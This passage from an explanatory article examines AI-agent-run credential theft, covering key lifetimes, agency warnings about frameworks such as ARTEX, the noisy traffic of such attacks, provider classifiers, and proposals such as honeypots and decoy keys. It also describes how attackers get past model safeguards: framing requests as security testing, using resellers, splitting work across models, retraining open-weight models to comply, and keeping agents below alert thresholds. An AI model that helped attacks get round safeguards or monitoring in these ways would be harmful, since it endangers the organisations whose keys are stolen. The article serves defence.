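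If each key is valid for one hour, every key stolen in the first five hours has expired by the end of the sixth. On average, half of the 500 keys stolen in the last hour have expired too, so about 250 still work. If each key is valid for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, almost none have expired. The keys were stolen an average of three hours earlier, so about 3 in every 2,160 have expired. That is roughly four of the 3,000 stolen keys, so about 2,996 still work.

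| Lifetime of each key | Keys that work at the end of the six hours | Keys that work a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 250 | 0 |
| 6 hours | About 1,500 | 0 |
| 24 hours | About 2,625 | 0 |
| 90 days | About 2,996 | About 2,960 |

A thief who plans to sell the keys would be in the position shown in the last column, or a worse one, because finding a buyer takes time. Even a one-day lifetime would ruin that business. But cutting the lifetime from 90 days to 24 hours does very little against a thief who uses the keys right after collecting them.

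An agent can defeat much of this defence by using each key as soon as it steals it. All 3,000 keys would work at the moment of theft, whatever their lifetime. This is a realistic problem, because the FBI lists the use of newly discovered credentials among the common signs of AI-run attacks. An agent with a one-hour key could copy a database within that hour, or use the key to create a longer-lasting credential. The FBI's November alert describes attackers who added their own credentials to existing applications. Narrow permissions help here, because a thief can't extend their access with a key that isn't allowed to create credentials.

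Short-lived keys also protect less if the thief still controls the server. When a key expires, the server has to fetch a new one, and the thief can steal that too.

### Official advice on AI attack tools

In the autumn of 2026, official warnings focused on what CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs use AI agents to automate stages of an attack, and many began as tools for authorised security testing. The attacker in the theft Google described can't have used the public version of ARTEX, the best-known framework, because it came out in July, after the quarter in which the theft took place. But the advice still applies to similar thefts, because CISA says the frameworks don't change the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target.

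Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant say their 30 October guidance, *ARTEX and Friends*, helps with repairing and protecting systems against "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". CISA urges defenders to review the guidance, among other resources, and names four frameworks besides ARTEX: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI.

Trying to remove the tools has achieved little. ARTEX's developer took it off GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596, or about 90%, first appeared after the removal. Security researchers and testers run some of these panels, so the count doesn't measure the number of attackers.

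Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the statement *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and said that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

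Good security practice is hard to keep up everywhere. A company may protect 999 servers properly and forget one. The NCSC warned that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The FBI warned in December that AI-enabled campaigns have targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. It calls the AI in tools such as ARTEX "Super Intelligence", but the label doesn't mean that attackers have a new, far more capable kind of system. The Hacker News adds that people still direct the attacks.

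None of these agencies has published a count of incidents. CISA has responded to "numerous" cases in the United States but has not separated failed attempts from successful break-ins. Readers can also misinterpret the few available numbers. The Hacker News reports that Storm-0940's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud customers' accounts, while the FBI's November alert describes the same number as accounts to which the attack "enabled access".

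### Noisy attacks

Other investigators agree with Google's November finding that the tools give up stealth for speed, which is good news for defenders. The FBI describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy. Its users' agents sent more than 500 requests to guess the names of a site's folders, and ran checks that took less than a second each to see what a stolen cloud credential could do. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that the autonomous agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools but left distinct traces.

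Software usually sends each website it visits a short label identifying itself, and some ARTEX traffic has "artex" in that label. Attackers can easily change it, and the FBI has seen labels with reassuring words such as "authorized". Agents' behaviour is harder to disguise. They make decisions quickly, alter and retry failed requests almost immediately, and use new credentials as soon as they find them. An attacker could slow the agents down to look more human, but would lose some of the advantage of using them.

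The FBI also warns that an attack may trigger many alerts and still finish before defenders can coordinate a response. Alerts therefore help most when they start an automatic response. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) likewise discusses the loss of stealth alongside the agencies' defensive advice.

The NCSC also cautions that later tools may be quieter if their makers decide to prioritise stealth.

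### What AI providers can do

A company that monitors how customers use its model can close an attacker's account during an attack. It can also train classifiers, programs that sort requests into harmless and suspicious ones, to recognise similar requests. Techzine reports that Google disabled accounts linked to the abuse described in its September report and that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, is using the findings to improve its classifiers.

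To stop a six-hour theft, a provider would have to act almost as quickly as the victims. Classifiers can do this because they check requests as they arrive, but they make mistakes. Legitimate security testers make many of the same requests as criminals, so a strict classifier would also obstruct their efforts to find weaknesses before criminals do.

Closing an account helps less if the attacker can easily get another. The NCSC blames the low cost of AI attacks partly on "illegal API resellers", who sell access to models without permission. An attacker can also split the work among several companies' models, so each company sees only a few harmless-looking requests.

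Attackers escape both measures if they run an open-weight model on machines they control, because its maker then has no account to close and no prompts to check. The maker may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with a copy can retrain it to comply, and the maker can't recall the copies.

Open-weight models are already popular with attackers. The FBI's November alert says that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX systems under attackers' control, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead of the rest. The FBI attributes this to the models' abilities, their fairly low cost and a lack of visible safeguards when users describe the work as security testing. Some of these attackers may have used the models through a company's online service instead of running their own copies, in which case the company could have closed their accounts if it had wanted to.

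An attacker who runs a model in a hijacked cloud account depends on the cloud provider for hardware. Large models need expensive graphics processors, and the provider can easily notice when a customer who has never used any suddenly requests dozens. It can then delay the request until it has checked with the account's owner. This wouldn't catch an attacker who uses a small model or owns suitable hardware.

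### Research on detecting agents

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that governments and companies should make detecting AI attackers a priority, since defenders can't disrupt an attack they haven't identified. They are less optimistic than the investigators of recent attacks that noisy activity will give AI agents away. They expect agents to vary their methods, write new code as they go and stay below the level of activity that sets off alarms. The tools that investigators have described so far mostly behave differently, but a company that relied only on spotting bursts of traffic would be unprepared if this forecast came true.

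One of their proposals is the agent honeypot, a decoy system built to attract AI attackers so that researchers can study them. A simpler version, which suits credential theft well, is a fake key that a company leaves among its real ones. No legitimate program has a reason to use the fake key, so an attempt to log in with it is a strong sign of theft. The company could set its systems to revoke the real keys automatically when that happens. An agent that tries every key at once, which defeats short key lifetimes, would trigger this alarm quickly, but a thief who stored the keys to sell later might not trigger it for weeks.

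Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want AI agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry identifiers that are hard to forge. Criminals would be very unlikely to register their agents, so the main benefit would probably be that unregistered traffic was easier to spot. The identifiers would help much less on the ordinary web servers that a mass scan reaches, unless the owners of those servers adopted the system too.

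A third proposal is to have AI sort the growing number of security alerts so that staff see the serious ones first. This is a more modest use of AI than letting it run the defence. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, though they can still do a lot with it. Martin reports that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough. An AI defender that guesses wrong could shut down a hospital's network, whereas an attacker's wrong guess may result in only one failed request.

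Mittelsteadt and colleagues also propose an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool signs of attacks. In the six-hour campaign, a single target might have dismissed a few strange requests, but hundreds of targets comparing records could have recognised a mass scan and traced it to one company's cloud account. To stop the theft, they would have needed to share the records and reach the host within a few hours. With a slower exchange, owners could still have learned which keys to replace.
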